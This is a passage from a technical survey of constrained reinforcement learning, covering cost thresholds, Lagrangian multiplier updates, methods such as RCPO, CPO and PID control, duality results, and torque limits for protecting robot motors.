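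An average over time is a much weaker replacement. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the probability of staying safe throughout with the probability of being safe at each step, averaged over all steps. Meeting a limit on this average is necessary for safety but not sufficient. On a trip of 1,000 steps, a limit of 1 percent on unsafe time allows ten unsafe steps on every trip. To guarantee that at most 1 percent of trips contain an unsafe step, the designer would have to lower the limit to 0.001 percent. The paper tightens the limit in this way, by a margin that keeps the system safe up to a chosen time.

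Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the replacement by giving each run a single score of 1 if the robot stayed safe throughout and 0 if it did not. The average score is then exactly the probability they want to control. They ran policies trained with their method on a humanoid robot and a small drone, although some assumptions behind their guarantees did not hold in these experiments. A per-step cost can achieve the same if the state records whether the event has already happened, so that the cost is 1 the first time and 0 afterwards.

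### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint rules out any solution that breaks it, while a soft constraint discourages such solutions but allows them. Researchers disagree about what counts as breaking a constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint soft whenever its threshold is above the minimum cost, so a limit of 25 percent on average torque counts as soft. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) calls its constraints hard, although one of them allows the unwanted behaviour 40 percent of the time.

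The two usages are compatible. The limit on the average is hard because a policy that exceeds it is not a solution, but any single instance of the behaviour is allowed. A specification is clearer if it states whether it forbids every instance or only an average above the limit. *SB-TRPO*, which is about hard constraints, also tests several existing methods with the cost limit relaxed to 15. In tasks where each contact with a hazard adds one unit of cost, a policy within that limit can still hit hazards 15 times.

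Sometimes no policy can meet the threshold. A robot on a steep slope, for example, may need more than 25 percent torque just to avoid sliding. The designer should decide in advance whether the robot stops, exceeds the limit or gives up another requirement, because otherwise the details of the training algorithm will determine which it does. Roy and colleagues describe a method by Calian and colleagues (2020) that automatically makes a constraint soft if the agent has failed to satisfy it for a certain time. This lets training continue, but it relaxes the limits that are hardest to meet, which may well be the most important.

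### Reward, constraint or fixed limit

Designers have discouraged or limited the simulated humanoid's torque in three ways. Farama's reward includes a small penalty for it, Tessler and colleagues capped its average at 25 percent, and the simulator allows no torque above 0.4 on any joint, regardless of the policy.

The choice between a reward and a constraint depends mainly on whether the designer knows what weight to give a goal or what limit to set on it. A constraint also suits a quantity that has to reach a certain level but is worth little beyond it. If a requirement must hold at every step and can be checked from the current state and action alone, a fixed limit on the available actions works.

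Gattami (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints*, points out that a per-step limit of this kind is equivalent to a list of allowed actions for each state. A designer who knows the lists can run an ordinary learning algorithm on the allowed actions, with no multiplier. If the limit is unknown, the agent sometimes has to break it to learn what it is. One of Gattami's examples is a search engine that ranks documents to maximize advertising revenue. The value of each document to the user, weighted by the attention its position attracts, must stay above a minimum.

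Simple lists fail when the consequences of an action come later. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop, even with hard braking on a dry road. If it is 10 metres from a red light, no action will stop it in time. The mistake came earlier, and preventing it requires predicting where each action leads. *Safety filters* do this by checking every action the policy proposes and correcting it if necessary. Mestres and colleagues note that such filters can guarantee safety but don't address how to find the best policy within the limits.

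### Constraints on a video-game character

In 2022, Roy and colleagues tested how well thresholds could replace penalty weights for video game characters. The two lead authors were interns at the games company Ubisoft, where agents had often earned their reward in ways that designers did not want. Ubisoft describes one agent that jumped for no reason and kept swinging its view back and forth, and another, playing *For Honor*, that ran away from its opponent to ambush it.

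In the researchers' *Arena* task, the agent has to reach a green tile. It should also look at a marker at least 90 percent of the time, and stay out of lava and keep its energy above a minimum at least 99 percent of the time. The researchers first tried to meet these requirements with fixed penalties. They chose seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a policy for 3 million steps with each combination of weights.

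| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them all and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

A finer grid or a better search method might have found a combination that suited all three requirements, and Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge helps. But each added requirement multiplies the number of runs in this kind of grid search by seven, so a fourth would take 2,401 runs.

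Their alternative uses only yes-or-no costs. The cost is 1 if the agent shows the behaviour at a given step and 0 otherwise, and the constraint limits the average over all steps. The threshold is therefore a share of time, which a designer can choose without knowing the scale of the reward. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues (2020), who worked with simulated robots and other kinds of costs, had to train an unconstrained policy first to find out which thresholds were reasonable.

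The full Arena experiment had five constraints. The agent could spend at most 1 percent of the time in lava, 1 percent above a speed limit, 1 percent below the minimum energy, 10 percent looking away from the marker and 40 percent off the ground. With any one constraint, the agent learned to do the task and stay within the limit. With all five, it learned a trivial policy that satisfied the constraints but no longer reached the goal, because almost any attempt to move towards the tile broke some limit.

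The researchers solved this by adding a sixth constraint: the agent must reach its goal in at least 99 percent of episodes. The agent then learned to do the task within all five limits. It learned much faster when they also used this constraint's multiplier to raise the weight of the main reward, which depends at every step on whether the agent is getting closer to the goal. They call this a *bootstrap constraint*.

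Training can also become unstable if the policy violates a constraint for a long time, because the multiplier can grow so large that it causes very large changes to the policy. As a second remedy, Roy and colleagues rescaled the multipliers so that the weights of the constraints and the main reward add up to 1. To test this, they trained an agent for 7.5 million steps under an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, and then for another 2.5 million under a feasible one. Training collapsed with ordinary multipliers but remained stable with rescaled ones.

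They then moved to *OpenWorld*, a much larger map with multi-storey buildings, tunnels, lava and 50 pads that throw the agent into the air. This time they set four constraints, tightening the limit on lava to 0.1 percent and lowering the required success rate to 80 percent. The agent needed up to 50 million steps, five times as many as in Arena, but again learned to reach its goal while satisfying the constraints.

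Using thresholds still required some tuning. Ubisoft states that the settings of the Lagrangian method stayed the same between the two environments, but its paper lists a learning rate for the multipliers of 0.03 in Arena and 0.00005 in OpenWorld, a 600-fold difference. The method also has a mismatch, because it updates the multipliers using the plain average of each cost but trains the policy on discounted predictions of that cost. With Arena's discount factor of 0.9, anything 44 or more steps ahead got less than 1 percent of the full weight in the policy's training. The results still show that designers can state several requirements in plain units and get a policy that meets them, in a case where 343 combinations of weights had failed with only three requirements.

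### When nobody knows the threshold

Designers often know what to limit but not where to set the limit. *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm for this case. It learns a set of policies that satisfy constraints, so the designer can see the options before choosing. In the earlier example with three gaits, an engineer would see the torque and return of each gait before setting a limit. The risk is that the engineer, tempted by a high return, accepts a limit that is too high for the motors.

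Sometimes the agent has to estimate the threshold. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) studies agents that receive a noisy reading of the threshold at each step, along with the reward and the cost. The agent averages the readings from the most recent episodes, over a window that grows during training. Its uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of readings, so halving it takes four times as many readings. A pessimistic version of the algorithm aims for the strict end of the uncertainty range, while an optimistic version aims for the lenient end to earn more reward.

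Zuo and He prove that the total violation over T episodes grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average violation per episode approaches zero as T grows. Most violations can still occur early, when the agent knows least. Their main example is a car on unfamiliar roads or in a country with different traffic laws. The car could get readings of a speed limit from road signs, but it is hard to see how it would get readings of the safe distance to another car in fog.

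*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) assumes that neither the cost nor the threshold is known. Its method learns both from preferences and aims for a constraint that works the same way as the true one. Other researchers infer constraints from recorded driving. These approaches are useful when people can recognise acceptable behaviour but can't put a number on it. But the threshold is a point on a learned scale, so nobody can compare it with a motor's data sheet or a traffic law.

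### Whether a threshold is less arbitrary than a weight

Thresholds arguably just move the guesswork to the choice of limit. It is not obvious why a motor should run at 25 percent torque rather than 30. Roy and colleagues let their character spend 40 percent of the time off the ground, while Ubisoft's description of the same work suggests a limit of 10 percent on jumping. Neither source gives a reason for its number.

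But anyone can see what the difference between these two numbers would look like on screen. A game designer who has never trained a policy can watch a recording, count the jumps and ask for fewer. An engineer can compare a torque limit with the manufacturer's rating, and a lawyer can compare a speed threshold with the law. Weights don't allow such checks. One of the two successful combinations in the search of 49 was 0.10 and 2.0, and nobody could have told from those weights how often the character would step in lava.

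This defence works only if the threshold is in units that people know. A discounted sum of 25 is hardly easier to discuss than a weight. Even a clear threshold doesn't show how much return is lost by keeping to it, but the Lagrange multiplier can supply that figure. In the three-gait example, if the robot may mix gaits, raising the torque limit from 25 to 26 percent raises the best possible return by about 1.8 points. The engineer can then ask the robot's owner whether that much extra speed is worth the extra wear.

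## Training a policy under constraints

Once the cost and its threshold are defined, training has to find both a policy and the multiplier λ that keeps the policy's cost within the threshold. Most methods run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and adjust λ during training.

### The training loop

The Lagrangian method repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for one or more episodes and record the reward and cost at every step.
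2. Calculate the cost in the form that the constraint limits, such as average torque per step.
3. Update the policy with an ordinary algorithm, using r − λc as the reward.
4. Change λ by a step size η times the difference between the measured cost and the threshold. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.

The last step in symbols, with $\hat J_C$ for the measured cost, is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - \alpha)\bigr).$$

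If λ had no floor at zero, a long run of low-torque episodes would make it negative, and the robot would then earn reward for straining its motors.

The loop is popular because it needs little new code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each policy change small.

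The reward r − λc changes whenever λ does, so any network trained to predict it goes out of date. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) avoid this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* by predicting future reward and future cost separately. Their agent combines the two predictions with the current λ only when it chooses an action.

### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

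Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), by Tessler and colleagues, is a good template for the whole family. It trains two neural networks, an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which predicts how much r − λc the agent will still collect from each state. The actor learns from these predictions.

The critic, the actor and λ have separate learning rates. The critic learns fastest, so that its predictions keep up with the actor, and λ changes slowest, so that both networks can adapt to it. For the convergence proof, the ratio of λ's step size to the actor's must shrink towards zero. Each learning rate's step sizes must also add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, so that the steps are large enough in total to reach any value and eventually small enough to average out the noise.

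A limit on average torque doesn't fit this scheme directly. A critic learns from the rule that a state's value is the current reward plus γ times the next state's value, which holds for discounted sums but not for an average over an episode. RCPO therefore trains the actor and critic on the cost's discounted sum, which serves as a *guiding penalty*, and updates λ using the actual average over whole episodes. If the robot averages 30 percent torque against a limit of 25 percent, λ keeps rising regardless of the discounted sum.

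Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with a plain Lagrangian method, which learned from whole episodes without the guiding penalty. In the task, a simulated Mars rover had to reach a goal on a small grid. Shorter routes passed more rocks, and the rover sometimes moved in a random direction. RCPO learned faster and its results varied less, both when the allowed probability of a crash was 1 percent and when it was 50 percent.

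The proof that RCPO ends with a feasible policy assumes that returns are bounded and that every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the real constraint. A local minimum is a policy whose cost no small change can reduce. For torque, Tessler and colleagues point to the policy that applies none, which minimises both the discounted cost and the real one. The guarantee holds if training can reach this policy from any starting point. But a robot that applies no torque doesn't walk, so the guarantee covers only whether the final policy stays within the limit, not how well it does the task.

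### How large a step

The step size η affects how λ approaches its final value, as an invented example shows. Suppose that after every change of λ the robot trains until its average torque is 0.35 − 0.2λ, and that the threshold is 0.25. Then λ should settle at 0.5, and each round multiplies the difference between λ and 0.5 by 1 − 0.2η.

| Round | η = 1: λ (torque) | η = 8: λ (torque) | η = 12: λ (torque) |
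|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (35.0%) | 0 (35.0%) | 0 (35.0%) |
| 1 | 0.10 (33.0%) | 0.80 (19.0%) | 1.20 (11.0%) |
| 2 | 0.18 (31.4%) | 0.32 (28.6%) | 0 (35.0%) |
| 3 | 0.24 (30.1%) | 0.61 (22.8%) | 1.20 (11.0%) |
| 4 | 0.30 (29.1%) | 0.44 (26.3%) | 0 (35.0%) |
| 10 | 0.45 (26.1%) | 0.50 (25.1%) | 0 (35.0%) |

With a step size of 1, λ approaches its target slowly, and the robot is over the limit in every round. With 8, λ overshoots and then settles. With 12, each error would be 1.4 times the last and λ would diverge if it could go below zero. Because it can't, it alternates between 0 and 1.2 forever. The robot's torque over all rounds averages 23 percent, which is within the limit, but the final policy depends on the round in which training stops.

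A step size of 5 would bring λ to its target in a single round. To choose that step size, the designer would need to know how strongly torque responds to λ, which depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward halves the response from 0.2 to 0.1 and moves the target λ from 0.5 to 1.

The example also assumes that the policy fully adapts before λ changes again. If torque responds one round late, λ settles only if the step size is below 5, down from a limit of 10, so the step size of 8 that worked in the table no longer does. This is the usual argument for changing λ slowly.

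### Which variable should move slowly

Szepesvári argues for the opposite order in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. His example has one state and two actions. The first action loses 1 unit of reward, the second loses nothing, and the agent must take the first at least half the time. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.5.

With a multiplier λ, the first action earns λ − 1 and the second earns 0. A policy that adapts fully to λ therefore has x = 0 when λ is below 1 and x = 1 when it is above. As in the two-state example, x jumps between 0 and 1 each time λ crosses 1, however slowly λ moves.

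If the policy changes more slowly than λ, λ can adjust to it. While x is below 0.5, λ rises until it pushes x up, and while x is above 0.5, λ falls until x comes down again. Because x's steps keep shrinking, x converges to 0.5. Szepesvári simulated both arrangements, with step sizes after k updates of 1/k for the slow variable and 1/√k for the fast one. In each simulation, only the slow variable converged. He notes that nearly all papers with two learning speeds slow down λ, and writes that this approach "just cannot work". He also says that he has not seen a complete analysis of his own proposal, and that he finds its oscillations and slow convergence worrying in such a simple problem.

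In the torque example, training settled with a slow λ because torque fell smoothly as λ rose. In Szepesvári's example, the cost jumps at λ = 1. This jump violates a condition that proofs for two learning speeds usually require, which is that the point where the fast variable settles changes smoothly with the slow variable. Neural network policies change in small steps and rarely adapt fully to the current λ, which may be why a slow λ often works in practice despite his objection.

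Updating λ quickly has a similar weakness. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the exact best λ is zero if the policy is within the limit and the highest permitted value if it isn't. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) call this a bang-bang response in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and propose a multiplier rule that avoids it but requires a short numerical search in each update.

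### What zero duality gap promises

For any λ, the highest value of L over all policies is an upper bound on the return of the best feasible policy. In the table with three gaits, this bound was 80 at λ = 1, 72 at λ = 2 and 80 at λ = 4. The lowest bound is roughly 71.8, at λ of about 1.8, and it equals the best return of a robot that may mix gaits. A robot that must use a single gait can achieve a return of at most 70. The difference of 1.8 between the lowest bound and this return is the *duality gap*.

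*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that constrained problems with discounted sums have zero duality gap if the policy may be random. The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy that meets every constraint with some margin (*Slater's condition*). This result is not obvious, because the return is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems often have a gap. The proof uses occupancy measures. Any mixture of two achievable occupancy measures is also achievable, so the best return is a concave function of the constraint thresholds, which makes the gap zero.

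The theorem makes λ easier to find. The upper bound is a convex function of λ, so any local minimum is also the global minimum, and the search involves only one number per constraint. The lowest upper bound equals the best achievable return.

Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't provide a way to find the policy, since calculating even one of these bounds requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem exactly. They extend the result to neural networks that can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε. The resulting error in how the agent spends its time is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. Training may still fail to find a network that matches the policy this closely.

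*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that the theorem makes constrained learning seem no harder than ordinary learning, apart from finding the multipliers. Girstl and colleagues go further and cite it as a guarantee that the Lagrangian method reaches the optimal policy, given unlimited data. The theorem alone doesn't support this. Even with a zero gap, policies that break the limit can be optimal for the Lagrangian at the correct λ, as in the two-state example.

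The duality gap can also return when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers policies that must do well under the worst case in a range of possible transition probabilities. It gives an example where the gap is positive but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

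### From many policies to one

Most guarantees for methods that update the policy and λ together, including that of Zahavy and colleagues, apply to the average over all rounds. One way to use this average is to store the policy from every round and pick one at random for each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and satisfies the constraint only on average over the random choice. In the torque example with a step size of 12, half the stored policies use 35 percent torque. The same group notes in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) that practitioners deploy the final policy instead. They therefore give up the guarantee.

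*Last-iterate* results are guarantees about the final policy. To get them, researchers add terms to the Lagrangian that make the multiplier λ change gradually with the constraint violation instead of jumping. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) subtracts (ω/2)λ², where ω is a small positive number. The best λ for a given policy is then the amount by which the policy exceeds the constraint limit, divided by ω.

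The drawback is a small bias, because λ can only be positive if the policy is slightly over the limit. In the torque example with ω = 0.01, λ settles at about 0.48 and torque at 25.5 percent. A designer could compensate by tightening the threshold slightly.

Their method handles several constraints and continuous states and actions. It can also produce a deterministic policy if the designer trains the agent with random noise added to its actions or parameters, then switches the noise off at the end. Under further conditions, this converges to the best deterministic policy, though a policy that keeps some randomness might still get more reward. The proofs assume *gradient domination*, which roughly means that training can't get stuck at a poor policy. This assumption is hard to check for a neural network.

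Lu and colleagues smooth the policy's response to λ in their work on last-iterate convergence. They reward the policy for its *entropy*, a measure of how random it is, so that each λ has exactly one best policy. In Szepesvári's example, with an entropy weight of 0.1, the best x is 0.27 at λ = 0.9, 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.73 at λ = 1.1. Because x now changes gradually instead of jumping, a slowly updated λ can settle. The dispute over speeds is therefore partly about whether the policy responds smoothly to λ, which a designer can ensure by rewarding entropy.

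They also bound the number of policy updates needed to reach a given accuracy. If ε is the acceptable error in both return and constraint, the bound grows as 1/ε² (ignoring logarithms) for a method that almost solves for the policy before every change of λ, and as 1/ε^3.5 for a simpler method that makes one policy update per change. Halving the error therefore multiplies the bound by 4 for the first method and by about 11 for the second. An earlier result that also did not require episodes to be able to start in every state had a bound of 1/ε^10, which grows roughly a thousandfold when the error is halved. These rates apply to finite problems. The 1/ε^3.5 rate also covers a simple class of policies built from hand-chosen features, but none of the rates covers deep neural networks.

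The group's augmented Lagrangian method is closer to practice. It adds a penalty proportional to the square of the overshoot. This penalty takes effect immediately, while λ is still adjusting, but a very large one makes the optimisation difficult. The method has a last-iterate guarantee in simple settings. The group reports that, with neural networks on simulated control tasks, the method performs about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization, so its advantage over them is mainly theoretical.

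### Borrowing from control engineering

A Lagrange multiplier λ, like a thermostat, is used to hold a measured quantity near a target. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary update of λ as *integral* control because, until it hits zero, λ is proportional to the sum of all past overshoots. This sum keeps growing as long as the cost is above the threshold, even if the cost is already falling quickly. By the time the cost reaches the threshold, λ is too high, so the policy becomes too cautious.

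Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) replaced this with a PID controller, which adds a *proportional* and a *derivative* term. If $g_t$ is the overshoot in round t, then

$$\lambda_t = \max\Bigl(0,\; K_P\, g_t + K_I \sum_{k \le t} g_k + K_D\,(g_t - g_{t-1})\Bigr).$$

The proportional term depends on the current overshoot and is zero when there is none. The derivative term depends on whether the overshoot is growing or shrinking. If torque is at 30 percent but has just fallen by 3 points, the derivative term is negative and makes λ smaller than it would otherwise be.

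*CSPO* (2026) explains that the method also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ so that the weights of reward and cost add up to 1, as in Roy and colleagues' rescaling.

PID control has three gains to tune, while the ordinary update has one step size, and it's not clear that the extra tuning is worthwhile. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID with several constraints at once and found that costs stayed fairly steady near their limits only in a narrow range of settings, for example with an integral gain of 0.001. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work for the claim that PID often does no better than the ordinary update in practice. Gains that suit one task also tend not to suit another. PID is probably worth trying if training visibly oscillates, but it is hard to recommend as a default.

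The 2026 method of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues uses *active disturbance rejection control* (ADRC), which includes the ordinary and PID updates as special cases. One of the two changes it makes is to add an *observer*, which keeps a running estimate of how everything other than λ, such as noise and changes in the policy, moves the cost. The update subtracts the estimated effect before it can build up into an overshoot.

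The second change is to lower the target gradually from the policy's initial cost to the final threshold. With an initial cost of 60, a threshold of 25 and a tightening speed of 0.1 per round, the target would be about 39 after 20 rounds and 28 after 40. This avoids a sharp early reaction but permits violations early in training, which matters if the training happens on a real robot.

On a standard set of simulated tasks, ADRC earned competitive rewards and, in the best cases, reduced the frequency of violations by 74 percent, their size by 89 percent and the average cost by 67 percent. The method also includes a formula for the lowest safe setting of the observer. This should reduce tuning, but the formula depends on how sharply disturbances can vary, which a designer may not know in advance.

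### Constraining each update

Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017. It extends Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the agent's behaviour. Among the policies that are within this limit and whose predicted cost is within the threshold, CPO picks the one with the highest predicted return. If the current policy is too far over the cost threshold for any such policy to exist, the update only reduces cost. CPO has no multiplier that builds up over training.

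CPO needs no step size for λ and is designed to respect the limit throughout training, which helps when violations during training do damage. But its predictions are estimated from samples and hold only near the current policy, so it can still exceed the limit. According to Tessler and colleagues, it also handles limits on discounted sums but not on averages, so they could not use it as a comparison for their torque limit.

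### A multiplier for each state

A single λ applies the same penalty in every state, which suits a limit on total cost but not a rule that must hold in each state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue that a single multiplier makes the policy too cautious in safe states and unsafe in dangerous ones. For example, a car might drive too slowly on an empty road and still drive too fast past a school.

The alternative is a neural network that outputs a separate multiplier λ for each state. Such networks oscillate even more than a single multiplier does. A network that has learned a high penalty for one state also raises the penalty for similar states that are safe. As the policy changes, it visits different states, so the network can lose the penalties it learned for dangers that still exist.

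To stabilise training, Zhang, Yang and colleagues add a penalty on the squared violation, as in the augmented Lagrangian. They also calculate a target λ for each state and train the network to match it, instead of adjusting the network's parameters directly in the direction of the violation. They report better safety and higher returns than existing methods.

It's not clear how often a separate λ for each state is necessary. In *EigenSafe* (2025), the multiplier should in theory depend on both state and action, but a single number worked well enough in the experiments because it grew large enough to enforce the constraints. A very large penalty can prevent violations everywhere if avoiding them reduces reward only slightly. A separate λ for each state is more useful when caution sacrifices a lot of reward.

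### Ending the episode

The simplest way to discourage a violation is to stop the episode when it happens, so that the agent loses all the reward it would have earned later. In Tessler and colleagues' Mars rover task, hitting a rock ends the episode. The loss is automatically in units of reward, and the agent doesn't spend training time on what happens after a crash.

This fails if the remaining reward is negative. The rover loses a little reward at every step to encourage short routes. Suppose it loses 0.02 per step and gains 1 for reaching the goal. A rover 100 steps from the goal can expect to lose 1 overall, so without a separate penalty for crashing it would do better to crash at once. Tessler and colleagues add such a penalty, of size λ, and the task is to find the value that keeps the probability of a crash within the limit.

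Ending episodes also suits only events that should stop the task anyway. A robot that briefly exceeds its average torque limit should carry on, and an agent that never continues after a mistake doesn't learn to recover from one. Milosevic and colleagues use a more gradual form of termination, in which each violation lowers the agent's chance of survival.

### When no policy can meet the threshold

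All methods that sum past overshoots have trouble with a threshold that cannot be met. Suppose the robot needs at least 30 percent torque on a steep slope, but the threshold is 25 percent. With a step size of 1, λ rises by at least 0.05 every round and reaches 50 or more after 1,000 rounds. By then, the task reward has almost no influence on the policy. RCPO can cap λ, but someone has to choose the cap, and it acts like a fixed penalty weight once λ reaches it.

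In *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) consider such thresholds common. Their example is a product manager who wants to improve one metric without letting another drop by more than about X percent, where X is often inaccurate and may be unachievable. They also note that in earlier work on hard constraints, including CPO and RCPO, training found no feasible policy for some tasks.

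Their method, MetaL, treats the constraint as soft by learning how fast λ should change. The effective step size for λ is a fixed rate times exp(η′), where η′ is a number that training adjusts. Each round has two stages:

1. On one batch of recorded experience, update λ with the current step size, then the critic and the actor with the new λ.
2. On a second batch, measure the critic's prediction error, work out how it would have differed with a slightly different η′, and change η′ so as to reduce it.

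Under the second-stage formula, when a policy that is over the limit collects more r − λc than the critic predicted, the step size usually grows, because a higher λ would lower the surplus. When the policy collects less than predicted, the step size usually shrinks, so λ rises more slowly. The constraint therefore softens in response to the critic's error, not after a set time or number of failures. Calian and colleagues chose this signal because it worked best among those they tried.

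Calian and colleagues tested MetaL on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Each task had one constraint, with some thresholds the agent could meet and others it could not. They compared MetaL with the same underlying algorithm, D4PG, run without constraints, with a fixed penalty weight and with RCPO's multiplier. MetaL and the RCPO version both started with λ at zero. They report that MetaL gave a better trade-off between return and violations than the alternatives across all four tasks.

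When a threshold can't be met, it doesn't determine whether a policy with a higher return and larger violations is better than a more cautious one. That depends on how much extra return justifies a given increase in violations. MetaL removes the need to choose λ's step size by hand, but someone still has to decide on this trade-off before comparing the results.

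## Limiting wear on a robot's motors

The examples so far limit torque as a proxy for making motors last longer, because training never measures motor life. How well this proxy works depends on what wears out motors and gears.

### What damages motors and gears

A motor produces torque by passing current through its windings, which heats them. This heat grows with the square of the torque. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) measured it on Unitree's four-legged Go2 robot. By their figures, a hip motor gives off about 12 watts of heat at 5 newton-metres of torque and about 49 watts at 10. The heat ages the insulation on the windings. By a common rule of thumb in electrical engineering, insulation lasts half as long for every 10 °C hotter it runs. The Go2 shuts down when any of its motors reaches about 86 °C.

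Gears and bearings fail mainly through fatigue. Every turn under load stresses the metal, and after enough turns it starts to crack. In the standard formula for ball bearings, the number of turns a bearing survives is inversely proportional to the cube of the load, so doubling the load cuts its life to an eighth. Impacts also stress the gears. When a robot's foot hits the ground, the gear teeth have to slow the spinning motor abruptly, which can load them much more than the motor's own torque does.

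Torque is the easiest of these to turn into a per-step cost, and squaring or cubing it needs no extra data. A simulator also provides contact forces, so a cost can count hard landings, but these forces are difficult to measure accurately on a real robot. For this reason, *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026) analysed ground forces in simulation. Temperature is easy to measure but makes a poor per-step cost because it hardly changes from one step to the next.

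### Holding average torque under 25 percent

In 2018, Tessler and colleagues limited average torque to prolong the motor life of six simulated robots while keeping them able to do their tasks. Swimmer is a snake-like chain, Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and Humanoid have two, HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner and Ant has four legs. They trained each robot for a million steps with RCPO, which adjusts the penalty weight during training, and with each of four fixed weights, including zero. The table gives the final reward, with average torque in brackets. Bold marks results below the 25 percent torque limit.

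| Robot | Weight 0 | Weight 0.00001 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94.4 (30.4%) | 65.1 (37.4%) | 16.5 (32.8%) | **11.7 (2.4%)** | **72.7 (24.0%)** |
| Walker2d | **3364.1 (24.6%)** | 3198.9 (28.4%) | **823.5 (13.6%)** | **266.1 (17.8%)** | 591.6 (25.2%) |
| Hopper | 2610.7 (31.5%) | 1768.2 (31.4%) | **865.9 (15.7%)** | **329.4 (14.3%)** | 1138.5 (26.0%) |
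| Humanoid | 617.1 (28.6%) | 617.1 (28.1%) | 1151.8 (28.5%) | 119.4 (30.5%) | **606.1 (24.3%)** |
| HalfCheetah | 2989.5 (37.8%) | 2462.3 (40.8%) | **−0.4 (13.9%)** | **−2.4 (13.9%)** | 1547.1 (26.7%) |
| Ant | 1313.1 (36.7%) | 1233.5 (35.9%) | **1012.2 (16.6%)** | **957.2 (16.7%)** | **1031.5 (15.2%)** |

A fixed weight doesn't carry over from one robot to another. A weight of 0.1 gave Humanoid its highest reward, 1151.8, but left its torque above the limit. The same weight brought HalfCheetah well under the limit, but with a reward of −0.4, meaning it made almost no progress. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a large penalty can dominate early training, before the robot has learned to earn reward, so the robot learns only to save torque. RCPO is less prone to this because its weight starts at zero.

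RCPO ended below the limit on Swimmer, Humanoid and Ant, and less than 2 percentage points above it on the other three. No fixed weight came as close on all six robots. A fixed weight of 100 kept five robots under the limit, but most of them earned very little reward.

On Walker2d, the policy trained without a penalty already met the limit and earned a reward of 3364.1, so a good search should have ended with a multiplier near zero and a similar reward. RCPO earned only 591.6, less than a fifth as much, and used slightly more torque. Tessler and colleagues list Walker2d as an exception to RCPO's better performance but don't explain why.

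The comparison was also coarse, because the researchers tried no fixed weight between 0.00001 and 0.1, a gap of four orders of magnitude. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, torque was well above the 25 percent limit at one end of this gap and well below it at the other, so a weight in between would probably have come close to the limit. RCPO's own multiplier probably ended up in this gap on HalfCheetah. It started at zero with a learning rate of 0.0000005, so even if training had updated it at each of the million steps, with torque at 40 percent throughout, it would have reached only 0.075.

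Chance also seems to have strongly affected the results. Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.00001 should not raise the torque of the best policy, but measured torque rose by 7 points on Swimmer, 4 on Walker2d and 3 on HalfCheetah. These increases are larger than RCPO's distance from the limit on every robot except Ant, and the paper doesn't give the number of runs behind each result. Humanoid also barely walked. It normally earns about 5 points per step for staying upright, so a total of 606 corresponds to roughly 120 steps, or less than two seconds.

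In the experiment, one set of training settings brought six different robots close to the same torque limit without a separate search for each robot. It is still unclear whether RCPO beats a well-chosen fixed weight, because the four weights in the comparison were so far apart.

### Eleven constraints on a walking robot

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), Kim, Oh and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST applied constrained training to real robots. They list five earlier controllers for legged robots that used between 7 and 16 reward terms, each with a weight to tune. They kept three reward terms, for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly. They turned the other requirements into 11 constraints.

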